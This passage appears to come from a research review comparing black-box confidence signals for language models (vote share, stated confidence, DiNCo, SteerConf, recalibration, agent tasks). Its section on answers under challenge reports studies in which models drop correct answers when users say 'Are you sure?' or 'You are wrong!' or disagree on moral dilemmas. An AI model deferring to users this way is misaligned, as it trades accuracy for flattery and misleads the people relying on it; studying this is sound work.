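| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |
| AIME | 0.664 | 0.817 | 0.826 | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.941 |
| Law | 0.574 | 0.594 | 0.614 | 0.668 | 0.654 | 0.681 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.746 | 0.808 | 0.663 | 0.754 | 0.803 | 0.821 |

In all three fields, and on 14 of the 17 tasks, the mix of vote share and stated confidence with two samples ranked answers better than either signal alone with eight. The exceptions are AIME and law, where eight-sample vote share was slightly better, and GPQA Diamond, where eight-sample stated confidence was.

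AIME and law are also the only tasks on which vote share beat stated confidence at every budget. In physics and engineering, vote share was slightly better at eight samples. The models answered about half the law questions correctly, and their stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones little better than chance.

The mathematics average calls for caution because a third of it comes from AIME, where gpt-oss-20b solved 98.2% of the problems by majority vote over eight samples. That leaves about one wrong answer, so the model's AUROC there depends almost entirely on how a single problem is ranked. Without AIME, the two-sample mix performs about as well in mathematics as eight-sample stated confidence (averages of 0.816 and 0.812) and uses a quarter of the samples.

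Del and colleagues also conclude that the signals combine best in mathematics, and they link this to the heavy use of maths problems in training reasoning models. The two-sample mix improved on a single stated confidence by 0.129 in mathematics and by 0.064 in each of the other fields, but without AIME the gain in mathematics falls to 0.079. Going from two samples to eight adds about 0.04 in mathematics, with or without AIME, and about 0.02 elsewhere, so the mix does keep improving for longer in mathematics.

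### Why the second sample helps so much

A second sample improves the confidence score but not the accuracy of the answers. When the two samples disagree, one is chosen at random, so accuracy stays at the single-sample level (89.6% in mathematics). Eight samples raise it to 91.9%.

With two samples, vote share can only be 1 or 0.5. All questions with matching answers tie, and so do all questions with different ones, which limits the AUROC of vote share alone. Stated confidence breaks these ties. Suppose both samples answer B, with confidences of 90 and 80. Then $V = 0.85$, $A = 1$ and $M = 0.925$. If one sample answers B with a confidence of 95, the other answers C, and the coin toss picks B, then $M = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.725$. A question with conflicting answers can outrank one with matching answers only if its stated confidence is more than 50 points higher, which requires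 the matching answers to have a confidence below 50. Reasoning models rarely state confidence that low, so in practice the mix ranks questions with matching answers first and uses stated confidence to order the questions within each group.

This also helps explain why the weight hardly matters. Any $\lambda$ above 0.5 only strengthens the rule that matching answers come first. Del and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 with two, five and eight samples and found nearly the same AUROC except at the extremes, where the score uses only one of the signals. A developer without labelled data can use equal weights.

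To explain why the gains shrink with more samples, Del and colleagues measured how similarly the two signals rank the questions. They used Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation that is high when both signals put most pairs of questions in the same order. The correlation was low with two samples and rose steadily as they added more, and it was lower in mathematics than in the other fields. The more similarly two signals rank the questions, the less they can correct each other. Some of the rise may only reflect fewer ties, though, because with two samples the vote share has just two possible values, which leaves most pairs tied.

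The study tested only three mid-sized models, all well behind the best commercial ones. Almost every task has a letter or number as its answer, so the study doesn't show whether the results hold for essays, code or summaries. It also doesn't report calibration, so the reader can't tell how often answers with a mixed score of 0.9 are correct.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small audit, compared vote share with stated confidence on OpenAI's commercial model gpt-4.1-mini, using 50 questions from GPQA and 50 from AIME. On GPQA, vote share correlated slightly better with correctness (0.31 against 0.21), but stated confidence was better for choosing which answers to keep. With so few questions, neither difference is reliable. On AIME, the model gave a readable confidence for only 3 of the 50 problems.

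### What the number measures

Stated confidence used to be a much weaker signal. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested five models on eight question sets. The average AUROC was 0.513 for GPT-3 and 0.627 for GPT-4, the best of the five. Most stated values were multiples of five between 80 and 100, which the researchers took as a sign that the models were imitating how people talk about confidence. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on GSM8K, it stated 100% for every answer. Since 93.6% of the answers were right, its calibration error was only 0.064, but the identical scores could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

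In the same study, agreement among five samples from GPT-3.5 reached an AUROC of 0.730, against 0.564 for a single stated confidence. Del and colleagues found the opposite when they compared the two signals at equal numbers of samples. But in their results, five-sample vote share still beats a single stated confidence in mathematics (0.761 against 0.713) and is about level with it in the other fields. The tasks differ, so the comparison between the studies is loose, but it suggests that stated confidence has changed the most since 2023, when it was close to guessing.

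Small models often still state confidences near the top of the scale, whether or not their answers are correct. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven models 524 trivia questions, with a plain request for a confidence from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the stated values were 95 or higher, and even the least extreme model reached 72.4%. Two models never gave a value below 50. The scores separated correct from incorrect answers only weakly, with AUROCs from 0.527 to 0.683, and that separation came from the few responses below the ceiling. Cacioli used temperature 0 and one minimal prompt, so a more elaborate prompt might produce more informative scores from the same models.

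Reasoning models also bunch their ratings. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) drew ten responses per maths problem from three small reasoning models, and fewer than 5% of the stated values were below 0.5. Such ratings can still rank answers well if the small differences between them are informative. Averaging several ratings also helps, because the mean can take many more values than a single rating, which leaves fewer ties. This is probably partly why stated confidence improves with more samples.

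There is also evidence that a stated confidence draws on the model's internal state. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that a representation of confidence forms while the model is writing its answer, before it has any indication that it will have to give a rating. The model stores this representation and uses it later to produce the number. The representation explains much of the variation in the stated number that token probabilities do not. A stated confidence can therefore carry information that a black-box user has no other way to see, but small models seem to lose much of it when they turn the internal state into a number.

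### Asking in a different way

If information is lost when a model states its confidence, a better question, such as one with a different scale, might recover more of it. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found that on the usual scale from 0 to 100, the three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of responses. A scale from 0 to 20 gave ratings that distinguished right from wrong answers more efficiently.

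In Cacioli's experiment, the models also had to express confidence by choosing among ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", instead of giving a number. Five of the seven then answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly, possibly because the prompt told the model to classify its confidence in "the answer above" without asking for an answer first.

Del and colleagues compared six ways of asking a model for its confidence. In three, the model states its confidence together with its answer. The prompt asks plainly for a number, tells the model to judge the quality of its reasoning, or tells it to treat the answer as fixed and reflect on how certain it feels. In the other three, the model answers first, then reads the question, its full reasoning and the answer in a second pass and gives a number. The prompt for this pass asks plainly for the number, asks the model to check the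 reasoning, or asks it to look for signs of doubt such as hedging and self-correction. The table shows the AUROC on nine of the tasks.

| When the model rates | What it is told to do | Mathematics | STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the answer | Give a number | 0.732 | 0.772 | 0.700 |
| With the answer | Judge the reasoning | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.706 |
| With the answer | Reflect on its certainty | 0.694 | 0.761 | 0.714 |
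| In a second pass | Give a number | 0.704 | 0.762 | 0.718 |
| In a second pass | Judge the reasoning | 0.738 | 0.764 | 0.715 |
| In a second pass | Look for signs of doubt | 0.676 | 0.720 | 0.680 |

The prompt to look for signs of doubt clearly did worst. The other five scored close together, and their differences are hard to interpret because the prompt about certainty scored up to 0.03 higher or 0.02 lower here than on the same tasks in the main results. All the main results use that prompt, although the plain request did better in mathematics and STEM. Del and colleagues report that a simpler prompt substantially improves stated confidence on AIME, so the prompt's wording partly explains why stated confidence did poorly there.

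A separate judging pass improves the scores too little to justify the extra computation. The best second pass beat the plain request by 0.006 in mathematics and 0.018 in humanities, but did worse in STEM. In that pass, the model has to read a long chain of reasoning and may write another of up to 60,000 tokens. A second sample also takes one more run, but it provides a new answer to compare with the first. On the same nine tasks, the two-sample mix averages 0.842, 0.796 and 0.751.

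A separate judge cannot read the reasoning of some commercial models. When Huang and Zhang (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, they had only an encrypted record of its reasoning.

### Training a model to state its success rate

Someone who controls the model's weights can try to remove the ceiling through training. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Cacioli tried this with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, to get the information in ten samples into the confidence of a single answer. Cacioli registered the design and success criteria in advance.

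The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each at temperature 0.7. Cacioli counted the correct answers to each question and converted the count into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The model then trained on its most common answer to each question, followed by that target. The paper's title uses the term "self-consistency", but the targets are based on success rates, which require an answer key. Ten identical wrong answers would be perfectly self-consistent but produce a target of 5%.

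The registered plan was to keep only questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The plan had failed, and the rules set in advance required stopping.

The filter caused this. Gemma got 48% of the questions right all ten times and 36% of them right none of the times. The filter removed questions whose majority answer was wrong, and with them nearly all the low targets, so the model learned to give 95% confidence on every question.

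Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the registered plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model, trained on the same answers with shuffled targets, stayed at 0.501, so the gain came from the targets and not from practice with the format. The new model's stated confidence can help flag wrong answers, but it is far from an accurate probability. The model used almost only two values: 95% for 498 answers, of which 77.1% were correct, and 5% for 494 answers, of which 22.3% were correct.

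Accuracy fell to 49.7%, almost exactly as far as with the filter, so the filter gave no protection against the harm it was meant to prevent. The rescue is also a single run on one small model, chosen after the first attempt had failed, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

Wang, Luo and colleagues ran into a related problem with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. One such method rewards a correct answer and subtracts the squared difference between stated confidence and outcome, as in the Brier score. This should punish overconfidence, but the model can learn only from values it actually states. If $\pi_i$ is the probability that it states value $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for doing so and $J$ the average reward over all values, then the training signal for the model's raw score $\eta_i$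 for that value is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

A value that the model almost never states has a $\pi_i$ near zero and receives almost no training, even if it would be a good one. After Qwen3-8B was trained this way, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two sets of maths problems, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

To fix this, they fine-tune the model before the reinforcement learning. They draw 50 responses per question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 1 if the response is correct, or 0 if it is wrong. On a question that the model gets right 40% of the time, correct responses get 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2. They then select equal numbers of examples for every target value, which restores the low targets that Cacioli's filter had removed. For wrong responses, the model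 trains only on the confidence, not the reasoning.

This preparation raised the AUROC after the same reinforcement learning from 0.824 to 0.863 on maths problems and lowered the ECE from 0.145 to 0.086. On general questions, which were not part of the training, the AUROC rose only from 0.694 to 0.713, while the ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.182. Accuracy rose slightly on both, so the accuracy loss seen with Gemma is not inevitable.

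### Answers under challenge

Another way to test a model's confidence is to challenge its answer and see whether it keeps it. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four models 200 maths and reasoning questions and followed each answer with "Are you sure?" or, in a separate conversation, "You are wrong!". The table shows the number of correct answers out of 200 and, in brackets, the number of initially correct answers the model gave up.

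| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 (2) | 166 (14) |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 (72) | 114 (30) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 (9) | 49 (93) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 (6) | 77 (14) |

GPT-5.2 changed more than half of its correct answers after mild doubt but kept most of them after a flat contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the reverse. If a changed answer were only a sign of low confidence, the two challenges should have affected both models in similar ways.

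BSDetector's second follow-up question, which asks whether the model is really sure, resembles the challenge that made GPT-5.2's answers less stable. Anyone using BSDetector with a newer model should therefore check how many correct answers score lower because of that question alone.

Saadat and Nemzer also asked models for a confidence from 1 to 100, which they added to the model's total for a right answer and subtracted for a wrong one. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 13,795 points, which they interpreted as good calibration. But it had 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones, so always saying 100 would have earned it 13,800. The total therefore mostly rewards accuracy. GPT-5.2's 8,543 points are more informative, because always saying 100 would have earned it only 6,600. To reach 8,543, it must have rated its wrong answers at 71 or less on average. Its stated confidence therefore did carry information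 about its mistakes, even though it readily abandoned correct answers.

An argument for a wrong answer can sway a model as much as a contradiction can. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested seven models without extended reasoning. When a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, they showed it a short argument for a wrong option. Qwen3.5-35B gave up 17.5% of its correct answers, and Llama 3.1 8B gave up 97.3%. All seven models gave in more often when the prompt said that they had written the argument themselves in an earlier session. The average increase was 7.1 percentage points.

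Huang and Zhang tested whether models give in to a user's disagreement more often when they are unsure, using eleven commercial models and 240 short moral dilemmas. They first asked each model every question 21 times to see how evenly its answers were split. Then they replayed a conversation in which the user disagreed, and a copy without the objection, because a model may change its answer merely from being asked again. The difference between the two is the effect of the objection.

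When the user stated the opposite opinion with fair confidence, the average effect across ten of the models was about 40 percentage points larger on questions where at least 4 of the 21 samples dissented than on questions where all 21 agreed. Giving in therefore partly reflects the same uncertainty that repeated sampling reveals. But the objection also changed some unanimous answers. Claude Sonnet 5 changed 17.5% more of them than in the copy without the objection. In the three models most affected by such opinions, unanimous questions accounted for about half of the total effect because there were so many of them. The objection had no effect on Claude Opus 5.

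A changed answer therefore reflects both the model's uncertainty and its tendency to defer to the user, which varies with the model and the user's wording. This makes it a poor substitute for a second sample. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-3.5. They added misleading hints such as "I think the answer might be ..." to the question and measured how often the answer stayed the same. Five samples with hints gave an average AUROC of 0.696, compared with 0.730 for five samples of the unchanged question.

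## Twenty-four methods compared, and newer ways to combine the signals

Del and colleagues' two-sample mix worked well on questions whose answer is a letter or a number. Wang and Zhang ran 24 black-box methods under the same conditions to compare stated confidence with agreement, including on free-text answers. The methods included BSDetector and two newer ones, DiNCo and SteerConf, that combine the signals in other ways.

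### The test and its results

The four models were Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Three of the four question sets have open-ended answers: TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require facts from more than one document) and CoQA (conversations about a passage). The fourth is a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Each model answered 500 questions from each set, reasoning step by step. Methods that need repeated sampling used five samples at temperature 1.

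Four of the methods use only what the model reports about its own confidence. The model can state one number for its answer, or use a phrase such as "I am not very sure" that the researchers convert to a number. It can also name two candidate answers and rate both. The fourth method, Verbalized Probability Distribution (VPD), asks for several candidates plus "None of the above", with probabilities that add up to 1. A response might give Paris 0.62, London 0.18, Berlin 0.05 and "None of the above" 0.15.

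The table shows averages over the four models and the three open question sets.

| What the model reports | AUROC, one response | AUROC, five samples | ECE, one response | ECE, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A phrase | 0.698 | 0.790 | 0.254 | 0.146 |
| One number | 0.722 | 0.808 | 0.235 | 0.121 |
| Two rated candidates | 0.746 | 0.820 | 0.210 | 0.119 |
| A distribution (VPD) | 0.771 | 0.825 | 0.141 | 0.086 |

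With a single response, listing alternatives clearly helped. Wang and Zhang suggest that it makes the model compare answers instead of judging just one, and that "None of the above" lets it express its remaining doubt. Calibration improved most on hard questions. Qwen3-4B got about a quarter of the HotpotQA questions right, and its ECE there fell from 0.64 with a single confidence score to 0.20 with VPD.

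Taking five samples improved all four methods, but the resulting scores are no longer pure stated confidence because they also include agreement between samples. Wang and Zhang group samples with the same meaning, average the confidence for each group and return the answer with the highest average. Their description doesn't specify whether they divide by the size of the group or by all five samples, but the results suggest all five. On HotpotQA, sampling cut Qwen3-4B's ECE for the single number from 0.64 to 0.32 while accuracy barely changed, so the average score must have fallen by about 30 points. Dividing by all five would lower the scores in this way because samples with a different answer would count as zero.

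Eleven other methods use only the variation between responses. The best of them, SelfCheckGPT, reached an AUROC of 0.783. It uses an NLI model to estimate how strongly each sampled response contradicts each sentence of the answer, then averages the results. Methods that compare embeddings did slightly worse, at about 0.77. The next table compares SelfCheckGPT with the methods that combine signals.

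| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.783 | 0.151 |
| BSDetector | 0.776 | 0.173 |
| DiNCo | 0.817 | 0.127 |
| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.162 |

BSDetector performed slightly worse than SelfCheckGPT, although both scored practically the same answers using the same samples. So on average, including the model's judgment of its own answers did not improve the ranking. One likely reason is that the answers here also came from step-by-step reasoning, so BSDetector could no longer gain from checking quick answers against more careful samples.

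More elaborate procedures did not do better. Wang and Zhang tested a method in which five copies of a model propose answers in different roles and five more copies re-evaluate them. It scored 0.787, lower than the method that draws five independent samples, each with a stated confidence. They suspect that copies with a minority answer switch to the majority answer, which can strengthen a wrong consensus.

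### How far to trust the differences

The best methods are too close to name a winner. SteerConf ranked answers best for the two Qwen models, five-sample VPD for DeepSeek-V3.2, and five samples with two rated candidates for GPT-5-mini. For GPT-5-mini, a single VPD response averaged 0.817 over the three sets, compared with 0.803 for DiNCo, 0.795 for SteerConf and 0.749 for BSDetector. A developer using a model like GPT-5-mini could therefore start with one call and pay for more only if the extra calls improve the ranking on labelled examples.

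The agreement methods also all score one answer generated at low temperature, while five-sample stated confidence, DiNCo and SteerConf each choose their own, so the mistakes to detect differ somewhat. Average accuracy was nearly the same for agreement methods (69.6%) and five-sample stated confidence (69.8% to 70.5%), but one set of mistakes may still be easier to detect than another. A gap of one or two hundredths between methods that score different answers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

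Individual results are even noisier. GPT-5-mini answered about 95% of the CoQA questions correctly, which leaves fewer than 30 wrong answers to rank. For open questions, GPT-5.1 judged whether each answer was correct by comparing it with a reference answer. Grading with a reference is easier than grading without one, but Wang and Zhang do not describe checking these labels against human judgement.

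On the multiple-choice questions, stated confidence had a larger advantage. A single confidence score from one response reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.692 for semantic entropy, which measures how widely samples spread over different meanings. TruthfulQA targets popular misconceptions, so a model may well choose the same wrong option every time, which would make semantic entropy low despite the error. Five-sample ratings of two candidate answers reached 0.848.

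Two methods designed for fixed options did best, at about 0.86. One of them, Think Twice Before Trusting, has the model write an argument for every option, read all the arguments and then assign probabilities. This can make the answers worse. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 66% right this way, compared with 78% when it simply answered. The other method replaces the option the model chose with "all other options are wrong" and checks whether the model returns to its original choice.

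### DiNCo: dividing confidence among rivals

DiNCo, short for Distractor-Normalized Coherence, checks whether the model would be just as confident in a different answer. If a model gives 0.9 to Paris, 0.8 to Lyon and 0.7 to Marseille as answers to one question, the numbers cannot be probabilities, because only one city can be right. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) introduced the method to correct stated confidences that cluster near the top of the scale.

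The model produces an answer $y$ and a set $D$ of rival answers, and states a confidence $c$ for each. DiNCo divides the confidence in $y$ by a total $\beta$:

$$N(y) = \frac{c(y)}{\beta}, \qquad \beta = \max\Bigl(1,\; c(y) + \sum_{y' \in D} c(y')\,u(y')\,k(y')\Bigr)$$

The weights $u$ and $k$ come from an NLI model. The weight $k(y')$ is the estimated probability that the rival contradicts the answer, averaged over both orders of the two texts. A rival that merely rewords the answer gets a weight near 0 and drops out. The weight $u(y')$ prevents double counting among the rivals:

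$$u(y') = \frac{1}{\sum_{y'' \in D} p_{\text{entail}}(y', y'')}$$

The sum includes the rival itself, so a rival unlike any other has a weight of about 1, and two rivals with the same meaning have a weight of about ½ each. The final score is the plain average of $N(y)$ and the agreement $A$ between the answer and the samples:

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}A + \tfrac{1}{2}N(y)$$

In the three-city example, both rivals are distinct from each other and incompatible with the answer, so all weights are 1. The total is $0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4$, and the normalised confidence is $0.9 / 2.4 = 0.375$. With an agreement of 0.8, the final score is $(0.8 + 0.375)/2 \approx 0.59$. If the model had given the rivals only 0.05 each, the total would have been 1.0 and the final score 0.85. The stated confidence in Paris is 0.9 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them on its own.

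If the two rivals were two wordings of the same wrong answer, each would count for half. The total would then be 1.65 and the normalised confidence 0.55. The lower limit of 1 on $\beta$ stops the division from raising low scores. Without it, an answer with a confidence of 0.3 and two rivals at 0.1 would rise to 0.6, although the model gave every answer on the list a low confidence.

The original version of DiNCo prompts for confidence in each rival separately. With five rivals and five samples, it takes 32% more computation than measuring agreement among the samples alone. In the paper that introduced DiNCo, measuring agreement among even 100 samples did not match its performance. DiNCo also produces very few ties. It reached 0.998 on a measure that is 0 when all scores are identical and 1 when all are different.

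Wang and Zhang tested a simplified version of DiNCo, in which the model lists five candidates with their confidences in one response. The competing candidates are then in the model's context when it writes the confidences, which may already lower them and leave less for the division to correct. VPD's prompt imposes a similar constraint by requiring probabilities that add up to 1. That may be why, even without the division, five-sample VPD did as well as the simplified DiNCo. The benchmark doesn't show how the original DiNCo would have compared.

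### SteerConf: changing the tone of the question

*SteerConf* (2025) describes a method that asks each question five times, with instructions that range from very cautious to very confident. A model that knows the answer should keep both its answer and its confidence when the tone changes. With $\mu$ for the mean of the five stated confidences, $\sigma$ for their standard deviation and $a$ for the share of responses with the most common answer, the score is

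$$C = \mu \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \sigma/\mu} \cdot a$$

Suppose all five responses give the same answer, with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.25. The mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation about 0.25, so the middle factor is 0.73 and the score is 0.51. None of the three factors can exceed 1, so the score can never be higher than the average stated confidence. This helps against overconfidence but can make scores far too low, as Wang and Zhang found when GPT-5-mini reacted strongly to the most cautious prompt. On CoQA, 96.4% of its answers were right, yet the ECE was 0.44. The ranking was affected much less, with an AUROC of 0.776.

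SteerConf also uses the score to choose which of the five answers to return. A developer scoring an existing answer would have to skip this step.

### A study in which stated confidence added little

The benchmark and Del and colleagues' experiments both support combining stated confidence with agreement. Results were less favourable in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026), which tested three kinds of evidence in 18 settings. Stated confidence added information to the other two in only six of those settings.

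The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the older open model Llama 3.3 70B. The questions came from MedQA (US medical licensing exams), GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, about 200 from each. Each model wrote five chains of reasoning per question without seeing the multiple-choice options.

The researchers call the new kind of evidence "geometry". They cut the reasoning into overlapping windows of 30 words, turn each window into an embedding, and measure how close the next-to-last window is to each candidate answer. They skip the last window because it often just restates the answer. If the next-to-last window is much closer to one candidate than to the others, they treat that as a sign of confidence. Their geometry score also includes how the five chains of reasoning vote, so it partly measures agreement among them.

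Coverage is more about the question than the response. A separate model proposes answers, and GPT-5-mini judges whether the correct one is among them. For stated confidence, the original model rereads its reasoning and rates its answer from 0 to 100.

Two separate models proposed answers, so there were 18 settings (three question sets, three models and two proposers). A statistical test measured whether each kind of evidence improved predictions that already used the other two. Coverage improved them in all 18 settings and geometry in 16. The average AUROCs for each model, calculated from the published results, show where stated confidence helped.

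| Model | Stated confidence alone | Geometry | Geometry and stated confidence | Coverage and geometry | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Much of the disagreement with studies more favourable to stated confidence comes from which signals the score already included. Del and colleagues added stated confidence to agreement alone, while Boubnovski Martell and colleagues added it to agreement, geometry and coverage. Including coverage also makes the comparison unfair, because coverage depends on a judge comparing the proposed answers with the official one, so nobody could compute it for a question whose answer is unknown. Without coverage, stated confidence raised the AUROC by about 0.05 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 for Gemini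 3.1 Pro, and it did not help for Llama.

The usefulness of stated confidence therefore depends heavily on the model. On MedQA, it was the best single signal for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while for Llama it was close to guessing on most datasets. Reasoning training can't fully explain the difference, because Gemini 3.1 Pro is a reasoning model and its ratings were only moderately useful.

Hiding the other answer options may have weakened the ratings further. Here each model rated one answer without seeing the alternatives, whereas the models in Del and colleagues' experiments could compare the options before stating a confidence. Both studies used MMLU-Pro. Wang and Zhang found that ratings improve when a model considers alternatives, but no experiment has varied only whether the options are visible, so this explanation remains a guess.

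The test may also have missed small contributions. With about 200 questions per setting, a modest gain can easily fail to reach significance, and the extra features can even worsen predictions on new questions. The study counts a prediction as correct if the candidate closest to the reasoning is correct. This candidate matched the majority answer on 94% of questions, so in a few cases the model may have rated a different answer from the one under test.

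Stated confidence also had an advantage in the same study. In some failures, none of the samples contains the right answer, and in others the right answer appears but loses the vote. Scores based on votes or embeddings were consistently higher for the first kind, where the error is harder to notice. Stated confidence was the only signal without this strong bias.

The geometry score had a higher AUROC than vote share, by a median of 0.060, when both scored the same majority answer. It requires reasoning in plain text and a list of candidate answers.

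### From scores to probabilities

None of these methods guarantees calibrated scores. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) point out in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* that anyone who deploys a model should first test it on questions with known answers, and can use the same data to correct the scores.

Their simplest correction is temperature scaling, which has nothing to do with the temperature used for sampling. It replaces a score $s$ with

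$$s' = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)^{1/\tau}}$$

The labelled data determine the single number $\tau$. If $\tau = 3$, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.73 and a score of 0.60 becomes 0.53. The order of the scores doesn't change, and any score above 0.5 stays above 0.5, so if a model is confident about questions it mostly gets wrong, no value of $\tau$ can lower those scores enough.

Mbacke and colleagues also train a small classifier to predict whether an answer is correct, using the existing confidence scores and the language model's record on similar questions. For each new question, the program finds the 20 most similar questions in a labelled reference set and checks which ones the language model answered correctly. The classifier is either a logistic regression or a random forest, whichever ranks answers better, and takes almost no compute to run compared with the language model.

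They tested this on GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, each with four question sets. The table averages the twelve results. The model's own estimate is its reply when asked how likely its answer is to be right.

| Score | Responses per question | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own estimate | 1 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| The same after temperature scaling | 1 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Classifier with own estimate and similar questions | 1 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
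| Best agreement score | 21 | 0.71 | not applicable |
| Classifier with agreement scores added | 21 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

Fitting a single number removed more than half of the calibration error except on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, where GPT-4.1's ECE fell only from 0.325 to 0.183. The full classifier reduced it to 0.040.

The record on similar questions improved the ranking very little, from 0.72 to 0.73. Most of the gain came from adding agreement to the model's own estimate, which supports combining the two. The better signal depended on the dataset. On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1's own estimate reached an AUROC of 0.895 and the best agreement score only 0.653. On SimpleQA, its own estimate reached 0.632 and the best agreement score 0.769. A classifier suits this situation better than a fixed weight like BSDetector's, which cannot fit both datasets,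 because it can learn from the labelled data which signal to use.

Training the classifier takes many labelled questions. The experiments started with 4,326 to 10,000 per set, and each model and task needs its own classifier. Wang and Zhang reserved only 50 questions per set for tuning, including the conversion of agreement scores to a scale from 0 to 1. Fifty questions may be enough to fit one number, but they are hardly enough to train a classifier with dozens of inputs. The record on similar questions also can't help choose between two answers to the same question.

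### Agents and tasks with many steps

An agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, such as searching for documents, reading the results and deciding what to do next. It can state a confidence at every step, but multiplying these numbers can misestimate the chance that the whole task will succeed when the steps depend on each other. Lin and colleagues show this with a coin toss. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed only if the coin lands heads. A confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each step, and the product is 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time. If one step succeeds only on heads and the other only on tails, the product is still 0.25, but the task never succeeds.

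In real tasks, an early mistake often makes later ones more likely, so the steps are not independent. Lin and colleagues measured this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent finds and moves objects. Multiplying Qwen3.5-9B's actual success rates for each of the first 20 steps gives a 49% chance of completing them all without error, but the agent did so 62% of the time.

Multiplication also magnifies overconfidence. In a separate experiment with chains of four unrelated questions, ECE was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the whole chain.

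Lin and colleagues therefore also asked the agents at every step how likely they were to succeed at the whole task. Each gap in the table is the average stated probability minus the actual success rate, so a positive gap means overconfidence. Agents had at most 6 steps in HotpotQA and 50 in ALFWorld.

| Agent and task | Tasks completed | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | −0.10 | +0.29 |
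| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four agents became more overconfident towards the end, although the late figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro is based on only 13 steps. Part of the reason is that longer runs tend to fail more often, and the agents did not lower their estimates enough to reflect this. For example, Qwen2.5-32B succeeded on 77% of the HotpotQA questions it finished in three steps but on only 13% of those that reached the six-step limit.

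Recalibration mostly hid this problem. When Lin and colleagues fitted one correction to all of Qwen2.5-32B's estimates, the calibration error over all steps fell from 0.125 to 0.028, but the overconfidence at late steps barely changed. A single correction can't fix an error that changes direction during the task. A developer would need to fit separate corrections for early and late steps, or give the step number to the classifier as an input.

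The stated estimates were also weak at ranking. For Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, their AUROC was 0.591, while a prediction from the step number alone reached 0.562, and the difference was too small to be reliable. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same questions, the stated estimate ranked better than the step number. For Qwen3.5-9B in ALFWorld, only the step number, not the agent's estimate, was informative.

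Confidence in single actions gave little warning either. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B stated an average confidence of 0.86 in its first mistaken action, and it completed only 10% of the tasks in which it made a mistake.

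## Wrong answers that the model repeats, and what a second model reveals

Most of the methods so far rely on evidence from the model that gave the answer, so they struggle to detect a wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how common these consistent errors are and how well confidence scores detect them. It counted an error as consistent if the answer at temperature 0 and all 15 samples at temperature 0.5 had the same meaning.

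Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on trivia and science questions, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the bigger models' mistakes.

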